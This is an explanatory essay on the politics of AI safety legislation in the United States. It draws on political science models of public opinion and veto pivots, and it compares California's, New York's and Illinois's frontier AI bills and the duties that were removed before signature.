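Gilens and Page are better known for their result about income. They estimated support for each proposal among Americans in the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile (a family income of about $155,000 in 2022). They also recorded the positions of 43 interest groups.

The views of average citizens, the views of the affluent and the positions of interest groups each predicted policy when tested alone. When all three were in one model, the coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while those for the affluent and interest groups were still 0.76 and 0.56. In that model, the government adopts a proposal about 18% of the time when a fifth of the affluent support it and about 45% of the time when four-fifths do. Support among average citizens made almost no difference. Several newspapers reported the finding as showing that the United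 States was an oligarchy.

Median-income and rich Americans usually want the same things, which makes it very hard to separate their influence. The correlation between their levels of support was 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. Bashir found only 185 proposals on which the two groups took opposite sides. Median-income Americans got their way on 47% of them, and with so few cases, the gap between the groups could easily be chance. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) likewise found that the rich won only slightly more often, and that their victories didn't consistently make policy more conservative.

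But when the groups disagreed, median-income Americans more often wanted to keep existing policy, which usually survives. They would have won many of those cases even without any influence on politicians.

Bashir also tested the statistical method on artificial data. He gave average citizens a true coefficient of 0.41 and reported that the method still estimated it as near zero in more than 20% of trials. Gilens was right to reject this test, because Bashir's procedure discarded about 95% of the artificial datasets and kept those in which average opinion had an unusually weak link to policy. Without that filter, and without a step that converted the outcomes to yes or no, fewer than 1% of trials give a result near zero. Bashir's counts from the real data don't depend on the simulation.

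Peter Enns, of Cornell University and the survey company Verasight, has challenged the result since 2015. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, he argued that even if politicians listened only to the affluent, people in the middle would get much the same policies, because the two groups' opinions are so similar. Gilens (2015) replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that the overlap was too small to leave middle-income Americans satisfied, and that the affluent were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favored. Enns (2015) answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this comparison used only 5.1% of the proposals, and that giving the middle group the same success rate as the affluent would have changed about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004.

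Enns's 2026 article makes a more technical criticism. To separate rich from poor, Gilens had also studied only the 723 proposals on which their support differed by more than ten points. In that set, support among the poor seemed to have no effect. Enns attributes this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears when someone combines the parts. A made-up example shows how:

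| Support among the poor | Chance of adoption if the rich like it more | Chance of adoption if the poor like it more | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | No such proposals | 30% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 70% | No such proposals | 30% | 30% |

In each of the two middle columns, a 20-point increase in support among the poor raises the chance of adoption by 10 points. If the two kinds of proposal are equally common at 50% support, the combined column stays at 30%, so the poor appear to have no influence.

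When Enns adjusted for the different starting levels in the real data, the coefficient for the poor rose from 0.02 to 0.33, and the coefficient for the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31. He doesn't claim that the two groups have equal influence. In his simulations, the corrected method also produced an effect for the poor when policy responded only to the affluent, because the two groups' views were so closely related.

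His correction also doesn't explain why, at the same level of support among the poor, proposals that the rich liked more were still more likely to pass. Enns suggests that business groups, billionaires or the politicians themselves may have favored those proposals. But the pattern could also be a form of the inequality that Gilens was trying to measure.

The disagreement matters less for a proposal that rich and poor both like. Enns's other analysis, which treats the public as a whole, is more useful for AI legislation. With all variables on a scale from 0 to 1, public opinion had a coefficient of 3.11, business groups had 2.37, and mass-membership groups such as unions had 1.11. The difference between the public and business groups could be due to chance. This evidence suggests that a popular AI bill has an advantage, but united opposition from business could cancel much of it.

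### What legislators know about their voters

Politicians can only respond to what they think the public wants, and they often misjudge it. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, analyzed 3,765 responses from state-level politicians in 2012 and 2014. They asked the politicians to estimate support in their districts on nine issues, then compared the answers with estimates from polls. Politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and the error was larger among Republicans. *A Crisis of Democracy in State Legislatures*, from the progressive group State Innovation Exchange, puts the error at 20 percentage points for conservative legislators.

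Legislators may misjudge public opinion partly because of who contacts them. Broockman and Skovron found that Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact legislators, particularly Republican legislators. Nobody knows in which direction legislators misjudge opinion on AI, where the conservative position is less obvious. But if they judge opinion by who contacts them, they probably give too much weight to company lobbyists and committed activists.

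Telling legislators what their constituents think can change how they vote. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, ran a field experiment in New Mexico in 2008, when the governor had called a special session on his spending proposals. They surveyed 10,690 residents and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote the way their constituents wanted. Because the recipients were chosen at random, this is stronger evidence of causation than any of the correlations above.

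The New Mexico case involved one vote on a new question about which legislators had few settled views. A larger attempt was much less successful. Kalla and Porter (2021), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 legislators to view an online dashboard of opinion in their districts. Only 11% did, and their perceptions of that opinion were no more accurate afterwards. AI is also a new issue, so district polls might have some effect if they arrive before legislators have made up their minds. Most published AI polls are national and provide little information about a state senator's district.

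### The public as a thermostat

Influence also runs the other way, from policy to opinion. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared a thermostat's signal for more or less heat with a public that asks for more or less of a policy. The basic equation is:

R = P* − P

People's demand for more policy (R) is the difference between the amount they want (P*) and the amount they have (P). Wlezien tested this idea with surveys that asked Americans whether the government was spending too little, too much or about the right amount. After spending rose, fewer people said "too little". For policy to respond to opinion as well, politicians must increase the amount of policy when demand for more is high.

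Suppose the strictness of AI law runs from 0 to 100, the public wants 60, and the law is at 10. Public demand for stricter law is then 50. If Congress passes a mild bill that raises the law to 30, demand falls to 30, even though nobody has changed their mind about how strict the law should be. If AI then becomes more alarming and the public wants 80, demand returns to 50.

Polls that ask whether the government has done "too little" about AI measure the gap between how much regulation people want and how much there is. The share answering "too little" can rise because people have become more cautious, or because AI has advanced while the law has stayed the same. A fall in that share after a new law wouldn't mean that voters regretted the law, but it could make a second, stricter bill harder to pass. This is one reason for supporters of strict rules to be wary of accepting a mild law first.

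The model works only if people notice what the government does. California and New York passed frontier safety laws in 2025, yet Navigator Research found that national support for more AI regulation rose over the following year. Perhaps most Americans hadn't heard of the laws, or worrying news about AI outweighed the laws' effect on opinion.

### Why AI bills may differ

The 43% benchmark comes from proposals that pollsters asked about between 1981 and 2002, when the parties in Congress were less polarized than they are now. It also covers proposals on foreign aid and arms sales to China, on which a president can often act without a new law. Some of the proposals concern the same issue. Bashir found at least nine questions about the North American Free Trade Agreement alone, each counted as a separate observation. The rate for measures that need an act of Congress is probably lower.

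AI safety has some advantages over the typical proposal in these studies. The gap between the parties is fairly small by American standards. This matters because Lax and Phillips found that state policy follows party and ideology more than voters' views justify. Legislators who haven't taken a public position can also support a bill without reversing themselves. But an issue that divides the parties less may give neither of them a strong reason to give it floor time.

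The AI industry is organized and has a lot at stake. Voters have had only a few years to form opinions about frontier AI, and many change their answers when a pollster adds another option. An 80% majority on a new issue may therefore help a bill's sponsor less than an 80% majority on Medicare.

No published study appears to have applied these methods to AI safety bills. Few such bills have passed, and California and New York are both large states with Democratic legislatures, so a comparison based on them couldn't separate the effect of opinion from the effects of size and party. A study like Lax and Phillips's would also need polls on the same specific proposal, such as mandatory testing or an off switch, with enough respondents to estimate opinion in every state. The existing polls mostly use different wording and report national totals.

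## Why milder bills are easier to pass

A ban is harder to pass than a reporting duty, even if the same share of voters supports both. The main explanation in political science is that every bill needs the consent of some people who want little change, and their consent is harder to get for a stricter bill. A pivot is a person whose consent decides whether a bill reaches the required majority. Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* argued that the decisive vote in Congress is the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, rather than the one that completes a simple majority. *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock* (Krehbiel 1996) had already set out the formal version of this argument, which predicts gridlock even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency.

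### A line from no law to a ban

Suppose every possible AI safety law falls on a line from 0 (no law) to 100 (a ban). Each legislator has an ideal point on the line and prefers whichever option is closer to it. A senator with an ideal point of 25 would vote for a bill at 40, because it is 15 points from her ideal, while having no law is 25 points away. She would be indifferent between no law and a bill at 50, and would reject anything stricter.

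In general, when there is no law yet, someone whose ideal strictness is i accepts any bill up to 2i. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) gives the rule for any starting point. If the existing law is at q and the person wants something stricter, they accept anything between q and 2i − q.

Now suppose that most voters and most members of Congress want a law at 60, but that the pivots want much less. (All the positions are invented.)

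| Whose consent | Ideal | Strictest bill they accept |
|---|---|---|
| The 60th senator, counting from the strictest, to end a filibuster | 25 | 50 |
| The member who completes two-thirds in the more reluctant chamber, to override a veto | 15 | 30 |
| The president | 10 | 20 |

A bill has to survive a filibuster, and then it needs either the president's signature or an override. So the strictest bill that can pass is:

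min(50, max(20, 30)) = 30

The formula takes the larger of 20 and 30 because support from either the president or the override pivot is enough. It then takes the smaller of that number and 50 because the bill must also get past the filibuster.

The formula doesn't include the public's ideal of 60, so the answer would still be 30 if the public wanted 90. In this model, public opinion makes a law stricter only if it moves a pivot.

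The same rule makes mild bills easier to pass. A bill at 10 is acceptable to anyone with an ideal of at least 5, but a bill at 80 is acceptable only to people with an ideal of at least 40. Everyone who would vote for the strict bill over no law would therefore also vote for the mild one, along with many people who would reject the strict bill.

The 30 is the most Congress can get, and it gets that much only if it can make the override pivot a final offer. If the pivot can hold out for something better, the law could end up anywhere between 15 and 30.

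### The minimum wage in 1989

The political science book *Revolving Gridlock* applies this reasoning to the federal minimum wage, which was $3.35 when President George H. W. Bush took office. About 80% of the public favored an increase. The book puts the override pivot at $4.00, 65 cents above the existing wage, so the ceiling is another 65 cents higher, at $4.65. Bush offered $4.25, but Congress passed a bill for $4.55. He vetoed it, and Congress eventually accepted $4.25.

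The outcome is within the predicted range, but the failed override does not fit the simplest version of the model. The $4.55 bill was below the ceiling, so the pivot should have preferred it to $3.35 and voted to override. The veto probably held because Bush had made a counteroffer, so members could side with him and still expect the minimum wage to rise.

A president who dislikes a strict AI bill could weaken support for it by offering a mild one. The legislator whose vote decides the outcome would then compare the strict bill with the mild one instead of with no law. Polls show the same effect among voters, most of whom prefer a ban to no regulation but no longer choose it when guardrails are also an option.

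### Changing one number at a time

Each row below changes one position from the original example and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Filibuster limit | President's limit | Override limit | Strictest bill that can pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| A new majority moves the 60th senator from 25 to 40 | 80 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| A new president has an ideal of 30 instead of 10 | 50 | 60 | 30 | 50 |
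| A new president has an ideal of 0 instead of 10 | 50 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| An incident moves the override pivot from 15 to 22 | 50 | 20 | 44 | 44 |

The new majority doesn't raise the ceiling in this example because the veto was a tighter limit than the filibuster. A willing president raises the ceiling to 50, where the filibuster becomes the limit. A more hostile president makes no difference, since Congress already needed to override a veto.

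Lau and colleagues put the incoming Senate at 56 Democrats to 44 Republicans. If every Democrat wants stricter AI laws than any Republican does, then the 60th and 67th senators, ranked from those who want the strictest laws to those who want the mildest, will both be Republicans. A large Democratic gain could therefore affect how strict a law can pass less than a few Republicans changing their minds would.

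Unanimous consent makes every senator a pivot, since any one of them can block a bill. The limit is therefore twice the ideal of the most reluctant senator. If that ideal is 0, no AI safety bill can pass this way. If it is 5, bills up to 10 can pass.

The European Union is a well-known example of a move away from unanimity. Its member governments had usually required everyone's agreement, even where the treaties allowed a vote. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, reports that after they introduced qualified majority voting in 1987, hundreds of pieces of legislation were passed and the single market was complete within five years. The governments had changed the rule partly because they wanted a single market, so the change doesn't fully explain these results.

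Tsebelis's wider theory covers any political system. He defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change policy. When there are more veto players, or they disagree more, fewer changes are acceptable to all of them. He argues that this is why President Clinton's ambitious health plan failed in the 1990s while smaller changes remained possible.

However, an additional veto player doesn't always make a bill harder to pass. A committee chair with an ideal of 40 adds no obstacle if the bill already needs the consent of someone at 15. A chair at 5 would lower the ceiling from 30 to 10, unless members could bypass the committee. A reluctant chair or governor can lower the ceiling for state bills in the same way.

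### What the model explains and leaves out

Opponents can weaken a bill without vetoing it. Cameron and McCarty show that if everyone knows everyone else's position, vetoes never happen, because Congress doesn't pass bills it knows will fail. A president who has vetoed no AI bill may therefore still be the reason one lost its strictest section. Senators also use filibusters both to block bills and to make a majority moderate its proposals, according to LegBranch's *How filibustering and strategic parties contribute to gridlock*.

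Repeated attempts don't help in this version of the model either. Cameron and McCarty describe a result by the political scientist David Primo, in which Congress makes the same offer however many rounds of bargaining there are. By this logic, reintroducing the same AI bill every two years will work only if the pivots change or somebody learns something new. In real politics people do learn, and a sponsor may discover on the second attempt that a senator was bluffing.

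The pivotal politics model correctly predicts that gridlock is common under both divided and unified government, and that bills pass with large, usually bipartisan coalitions. But Magazinnik (2020), in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, lists parties, interest groups and issues with more than one dimension among its omissions.

All three assumptions matter for AI legislation. The assumption that bills can be placed on a single line from mild to strict is especially doubtful, because a senator may care more about which agency is in charge, or whether the bill overrides state laws, than about strictness. That could help a strict bill if its sponsors can offer the senator something on one of those other issues, but it could also defeat a mild bill.

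### Costs, lobbying and blame

The spatial model doesn't explain why pivots want what they want. One theory, from the political scientist James Q. Wilson, is about who pays for a policy and who benefits. DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, summarizes his four types:

| | Many people benefit | A few benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Many people pay | Majoritarian politics | Client politics |
| A few pay | Entrepreneurial politics | Interest-group politics |

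Rules for frontier developers mostly fall under entrepreneurial politics, because a handful of companies would pay for them and nearly everyone would get a small reduction in risk. A company that could lose billions of dollars from a pause has a strong reason to hire lobbyists, while a citizen has little reason to spend an evening writing to a senator. The political scientist Melnick describes the same problem with clean air, drawing on Mancur Olson's theory that small groups organize more easily than large ones. Stricter rules usually cost companies more, so the theory also predicts that they will face more opposition.

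But organized companies don't always win. Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970 despite the costs to industry. Wilson's label refers to the politicians and campaigners who can sometimes rouse a large, unorganized public, often after a scandal or disaster.

DeLong also cites an objection from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asked what happens when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed. AI is a good example. A pause would hurt developers, but it might also hurt hospitals and small businesses that expected better tools, or it might spare everyone a catastrophe.

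The mildest rules may require almost nothing new of the leading developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before California required them. Such a requirement gives these companies little reason to oppose it, and it makes their competitors do the same work. It still constrains the leaders somewhat, because they can't drop the practice when it becomes inconvenient.

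Party leaders can try to win the votes that a strict bill lacks by offering local spending or concessions elsewhere in the bill. According to *Keith Krehbiel* (Andrews, 2015), an article about Krehbiel's research with Adam Meirowitz and Alan Wiseman, leaders have to offer more as a bill moves away from the center, because more members want something in return and each of them wants more. To pass the Obama-era health care law, Democrats offered a special Medicaid deal to win over a Nebraska senator and dropped several provisions that would have increased federal power over insurers and drug companies. The sponsors of a strict AI bill might likewise have to weaken or drop some provisions to pass the rest.

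Legislators also worry about blame. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), R. Douglas Arnold argued that voters can hold a legislator responsible for a policy only if they can see its effect, connect it to a government action, and connect that action to the legislator. A shutdown order that disabled a bank's software would meet all three conditions if the legislator had voted for the law behind it. If an AI system caused harm because a committee chair never scheduled a bill, voters would find it harder to know whom to blame.

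*Revolving Gridlock* describes this worry in the 1988 debate on the minimum wage, when studies predicted that an increase could cost up to a million jobs. Elections were weeks away, most incumbents expected to win, and neither chamber held a final vote on the bill. But the book also argues that when the public thinks existing policy is failing, legislators may accept a large and risky change so as not to look passive. A serious AI incident could therefore do more than move a pivot slightly, because voters might punish legislators for inaction.

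### Support in public and symbolic laws

A legislator can benefit from a strict bill that never passes. In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), David Mayhew called this position-taking, which means making a public statement that voters will like, whether or not it leads to anything. In 1988 the Democratic sponsors of a minimum wage increase were fairly sure that Republicans would filibuster it or President Reagan would veto it. They brought the bill up anyway, partly to embarrass Bush, who had endorsed an increase during his campaign.

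If position-taking is common in AI policy, legislators will introduce many strict bills and spend little effort getting them through committee. A long list of cosponsors would then be weak evidence that a bill was close to passing. Position-taking can still affect later votes, because a member who has publicly supported an off switch will find it harder to vote against one.

Mild laws can also be partly for show. In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), Murray Edelman argued that large, unorganized groups often get reassurance from a law while organized groups get the practical benefits. A requirement to publish safety frameworks could work this way if officials never read them or punished companies for ignoring them. But a mild law that required companies to report serious incidents could have practical value, because it could give officials information they would otherwise never see.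 Observers can tell whether a law is mainly symbolic by looking at how the agency uses its powers after the publicity has faded.

### How to test the explanations

These theories overlap, and there are simpler explanations. Voters themselves may prefer the middle option, strict bills may be harder to write and enforce, or sponsors may choose mild bills as a first step. Each explanation makes different predictions.

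| Explanation | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pivots want little change | Strict bills start passing when a pivot changes, even if public opinion doesn't | Strict bills keep failing after the pivots have moved |
| Companies resist costly rules | A duty passes more easily once leading companies already follow it | Bills that companies oppose do as well as those they accept |
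| Voters prefer the middle option | Legislatures stop at about the strictness that most voters choose | Measures that voters choose over milder ones keep failing |
| Strict bills are hard to draft or enforce | Bills pass once sponsors fix the practical defects | Opponents still refuse after the defects are gone |
| Mild bills are first steps | Legislatures strengthen them later | Mild laws stay the same or get weaker |

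Voters' preferences are a good explanation for the failure of a ban, which loses heavily to guardrails when people have to choose between the two. They are a weaker explanation for the lack of a federal off-switch law, because support for an off switch is very high. However, pollsters haven't asked people to choose between an off switch and a milder duty such as incident reporting. If most people chose reporting, voters' preferences would be a much more convincing explanation for the lack of an off-switch law.

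Rules for shutting down AI systems are hard to draft. A company can switch off its own servers, but it can't recall copies of a model that other people have downloaded. A bill also has to define a shutdown and set the conditions for ordering one. Yet Congress has written strict rules for other complicated products, and drug companies need federal approval before they can sell a new medicine. Drug regulators can rely on established clinical trials, while tests for dangerous AI abilities are much newer. These problems can explain why a bill takes years to finish, but they don't explain well why a committee would never hold a markup, where members could fix them.

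Legislators may also give practical objections because these sound better than saying that a donor dislikes the bill. Sponsors can test this by fixing the defect an opponent cites. If the opponent then finds another, the objection was probably not about drafting.

The first-step explanation will take longer to check because the California and New York laws date only from 2025. New York's governor required an amendment that made the state's law milder, but one early amendment made as a condition of signing is little evidence of what legislatures will do over ten years.

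No single explanation is likely to account for every bill. Wilson himself doubted that one theory could explain all regulation, and compared such a theory to a single explanation for every disease.

### Whether a mild law helps or hurts a stricter one

Supporters of strict rules have to decide whether to accept a mild law when they can get one. The argument against accepting is that a mild law reduces the pressure for a stronger one. Once it passes, voters may demand less regulation, as the thermostat model predicts. Legislators can also claim to have dealt with the problem, and companies can ask for time to see how the new rules work.

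In the spatial model, passing a mild law can also make a stricter one harder to pass later. Suppose Congress passes a law at 30, and a serious incident later moves the 60th senator to 60 and the override pivot to 40, while the president stays at 10. With no earlier law, Congress could then pass one as strict as 80, because the override pivot would accept anything up to 2 × 40. With a law already at 30, that pivot accepts only up to 2 × 40 − 30 = 50. The limit is 30 points lower because the alternative to a strict bill is now a tolerable law instead of no law. Magazinnik draws the same general lesson from Krehbiel's model, that a moderate status quo is hard to move and a more extreme one allows a larger change.

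The argument for holding out depends on an incident occurring and leaving time to pass a better law. If no incident occurs, the supporters who held out have no law. If the incident is a catastrophe, even a modest rule might have prevented it or made it less severe.

A mild law can also create institutions that make a stricter one possible. An agency that receives incident reports gains trained staff, legal definitions and evidence to show legislators. In the example, this evidence would offset the mild law's effect on the ceiling if it moved the override pivot from 40 to 55, since 2 × 55 − 30 = 80. That is a large additional shift, but the country would have a law in the meantime.

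The mild law may also lose some of its effect as AI advances. During the 1980s, inflation cut the purchasing power of the minimum wage by about a quarter, and Congress raised the wage even though its members had not become more liberal. If AI progress left a law at 30 with only the effect of a law at 10, the pivot at 40 would accept bills up to 70.

The type of institution also matters. DeLong notes that, according to Wilson's volume, an agency's early history can affect its development years later. An office that starts by filing companies' safety documents might build the expertise to inspect their systems or might continue only to file documents.

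The history of American drug regulation gives some support to both sides. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned mislabeled and adulterated medicines but didn't require proof of safety. Congress didn't add that requirement until 1938, after a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed more than 100 people. But the Food and Drug Administration already had inspectors who could trace the bottles, and the 1906 law allowed them to seize the medicine on the narrow ground that an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one didn't.

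## State bills compared, and what was cut before signature

State legislatures are a good place to test these explanations because they have passed hundreds of AI laws, while Congress has passed very few. The handful of state laws on catastrophic risk were heavily negotiated, and comparing their drafts with the final texts shows which duties were cut.

### How many AI bills pass

State legislators introduced 634 AI bills in 2024 and enacted 99, according to MultiState.ai's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, a year-end count by a service that tracks legislation. In 2025 they introduced 1,208 and enacted 144. The success rate fell from 16% to 12%, which is roughly in line with the average for state bills on all subjects. MultiState.ai's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) puts that average at under 15%. The real rate for AI bills is slightly higher, because the service counts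 New York's companion bills separately at introduction but as one law on passage.

The pace in 2026 was similar. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from an advocacy group for startups, counts more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, found 109 new AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. Only 29 states had enacted one, down from 39, and pressure from the Trump administration may be part of the reason. But Republican states were about as active as Democratic ones. Where one party held the governorship and both chambers, 61% of Republican states and 69% of Democratic states had enacted an AI law. (Brennen's total for all of 2025 is 159 and not 144, because researchers disagree about what counts as an AI law.)

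These totals say little about strictness. MultiState.ai sorted the 136 laws that it had found by 21 November 2025:

| Kind of law | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 65 | 48% |
| Rules for the government's own use of AI | 19 | 14% |
| No duties for anyone, such as a study group | 26 | 19% |
| Duties for private companies that build or use AI | 26 | 19% |

Most of the 26 laws in the bottom row cover one industry or use, such as therapy chatbots or health insurance decisions. California's SB 53 was the only frontier safety law among them because New York's governor had not yet signed the RAISE Act. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), which covers a longer period, found that 33 of 276 state AI laws from 2023 to 2025 regulated developers or deployers.

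A count of enacted measures can even go up when a legislature weakens a law. Steptoe lists New York's amendment to the RAISE Act as enacted, although it removed some of the original act's duties. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) also lists Utah's SB 226 of 2025 as enacted, although it narrowed an existing requirement to tell people when they are dealing with AI.

Gluck and her coauthors at the Future of Privacy Forum tracked 210 bills that affected industry in 2025. About 3% of them, or six or seven, concerned frontier models, and two of those (SB 53 and RAISE) passed both chambers. That is a higher rate than for AI bills in general, but two successes in two Democratic states are too few to show that frontier bills have an advantage.

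### California tries twice

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both of California's frontier safety bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. The sponsor, the governor and the party in control of the legislature were the same both times, so these two bills are probably the most informative comparison available.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
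|---|---|---|
| Who had the main duties | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, if their revenue is over $500 million |
| Shutdown capability | Required before training | None |
| Liability | Duty to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm; the attorney general could sue | No duty of care |
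| Audits | Every year, by an outside auditor | None; developers disclose whether they use outside assessors |
| Safety framework | Written protocol, published with redactions | Published framework |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, or 30% for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation |

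California's SB 1047 was titled the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". After developers of open models objected, Wiener limited this requirement to copies under the developer's control.

The penalties also differ greatly. For a model trained with $500 million worth of computing power, the maximum for a first violation would have been $50 million under SB 1047. Under SB 53 it is $1 million, or 0.2 percent of what the company spent on that computing power.

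SB 53 is stricter in some respects. It covers the risk that a developer loses control of its AI, which *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes as an addition to what earlier American bills covered. It also requires large developers to summarize for the state the risks from models that they use only internally.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, as did venture capital firms and several California Democrats in Congress. They argued mainly that it would slow innovation and discourage developers from releasing open models. Supporters included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The industry was less hostile to SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it before the final votes, although trade groups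 including the California Chamber of Commerce still opposed it.

SB 1047 lost several of its stricter parts before it reached Newsom. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version, describes a new state body that would oversee the development of powerful models. By August, Wiener had dropped the plan for this body and restricted the penalties available before any harm occurred.

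These concessions didn't stop opposition from growing. The Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). At the end of August, the Assembly passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate approved the amended version 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Legislators may have been reacting more to the campaign against the bill than to its text.

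Still, both chambers of the largest state's legislature voted by wide margins for a shutdown mandate. One person stopped it.

### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that SB 1047 applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He said this "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also said the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting and imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large model.

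Newsom's objection that SB 1047 covered only the largest models was probably not decisive in his veto, because he later signed SB 53, which has the same limitation. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test, so its main duties don't cover a small company with a dangerous model. A draft of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers might pose a catastrophic risk. This would have partly addressed Newsom's objection, but the legislature removed it.

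Newsom's complaint about strict standards fits the outcome much better. SB 53 removed the shutdown duty, the duty of care and the audits, and cut the penalties. Newsom was also under pressure from companies that employ many Californians and pay a lot of tax in the state.

Several other developments between the two bills could each have made Newsom more willing to sign SB 53. A report he had commissioned on frontier AI came out in June 2025 and strongly emphasized transparency, so the bill could follow advice from his own experts. More companies had also published safety frameworks, after 20 of them signed commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In July 2025, an effort in Congress to block state AI laws failed.

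There is no sign that the public had lost interest in strict rules. The rival polls on SB 1047 had conflicting results, but in both years national polls found that the public favored AI regulation in general.

A smaller change to SB 53 may be the most telling. CSIS reports that the bill had no audit requirement at first, gained one in July 2025, and lost it before the final vote. On audits, the final bill only requires companies to disclose whether they use outside assessors. Public opinion on audits can't have changed much in those two months, and the governor and sponsor were the same.

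### New York's governor rewrites a law

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on the condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the chapter amendment on 27 March 2026.

| | As passed in June 2025 | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who had duties | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue of over $500 million |
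| Dangerous models | Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Safety framework | Written protocol, published with redactions | Published framework |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Definition of a catastrophe | At least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
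| Loss of control | Not among the listed risks | Listed |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

The ban on releasing dangerous models was the strictest part of the original act. It would have given a court grounds to find that a company shouldn't have released a model, even if its paperwork was in order. After the amendment, a developer has to describe how it manages the risk and follow its own description.

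The bill had already become milder before June. According to CSIS, the first version required third-party audits and protected whistleblowers, and neither provision is in the final law. (Accounts differ on when the audits went, since Steptoe still lists them in its summary of the act that Hochul signed in December.)

Although the amendment weakened other parts of the bill, it kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, so a developer usually has to report an incident to New York 12 days before it has to report it to California. The amended law also covers loss of control and smaller catastrophes, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke favorably of the amended law while asking Congress for a national one.

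The legislature had passed the act by wide margins, but Hochul could make legislators choose between a milder law and no law. The vote on the original act is therefore a poor guide to the law New York has today.

Neither version of the RAISE Act includes a shutdown requirement. CSIS also found none in SB 53 or the newer bills from Illinois and Michigan, and concluded that the kill switch had "lost traction". The measure was popular and had passed a legislature once, but after a veto it disappeared from the leading state bills. Sponsors may have left it out to avoid another veto, or because other provisions mattered more to them.

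### Illinois passes mandatory audits

Illinois showed that a state could enact more than transparency rules when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. CSIS had written earlier that the heaviest approaches had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

The law includes the familiar framework, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It also bans developing or operating a frontier model unless the developer has filed a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency and paid a fee. This seems closer to registration than to licensing, because the developer doesn't need the agency's approval. Steptoe gives the incident reporting deadline as 72 hours, while CSIS gives 15 days for most incidents.

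Illinois kept mandatory audits in SB 315 after California and New York had both dropped them, so transparency rules are not the only kind that can pass. But an audit is only one step above incident reporting on the scale from a study commission to a ban. If auditors check only whether a company follows its own plan, a company with a weak plan can pass the audit. The audits don't begin until 2028, according to Engine, so developers have time to prepare or to lobby for changes.

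Engine also reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing similar ones elsewhere. This supports the theory that a duty passes more easily when leading companies accept it. But OpenAI might equally have endorsed the bill because it already looked likely to pass, since a company that expects to lose has good reason to offer support and ask for a later start date. It might also prefer a state law that Congress could copy to a stricter one that it can't predict.

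The industry wasn't united. The trade association CCIA lists the Illinois audits among state measures that it thinks will leave companies with conflicting obligations (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*).

Illinois legislators also had several other frontier bills to choose from:

| Proposal | Main content | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 315 | Framework, incident reports, annual audits | Law |
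| HB 4799 / SB 3312 | Framework, incident reports | Failed |
| HB 4705 / SB 3261 | Safety and child protection plan, audits | Failed |
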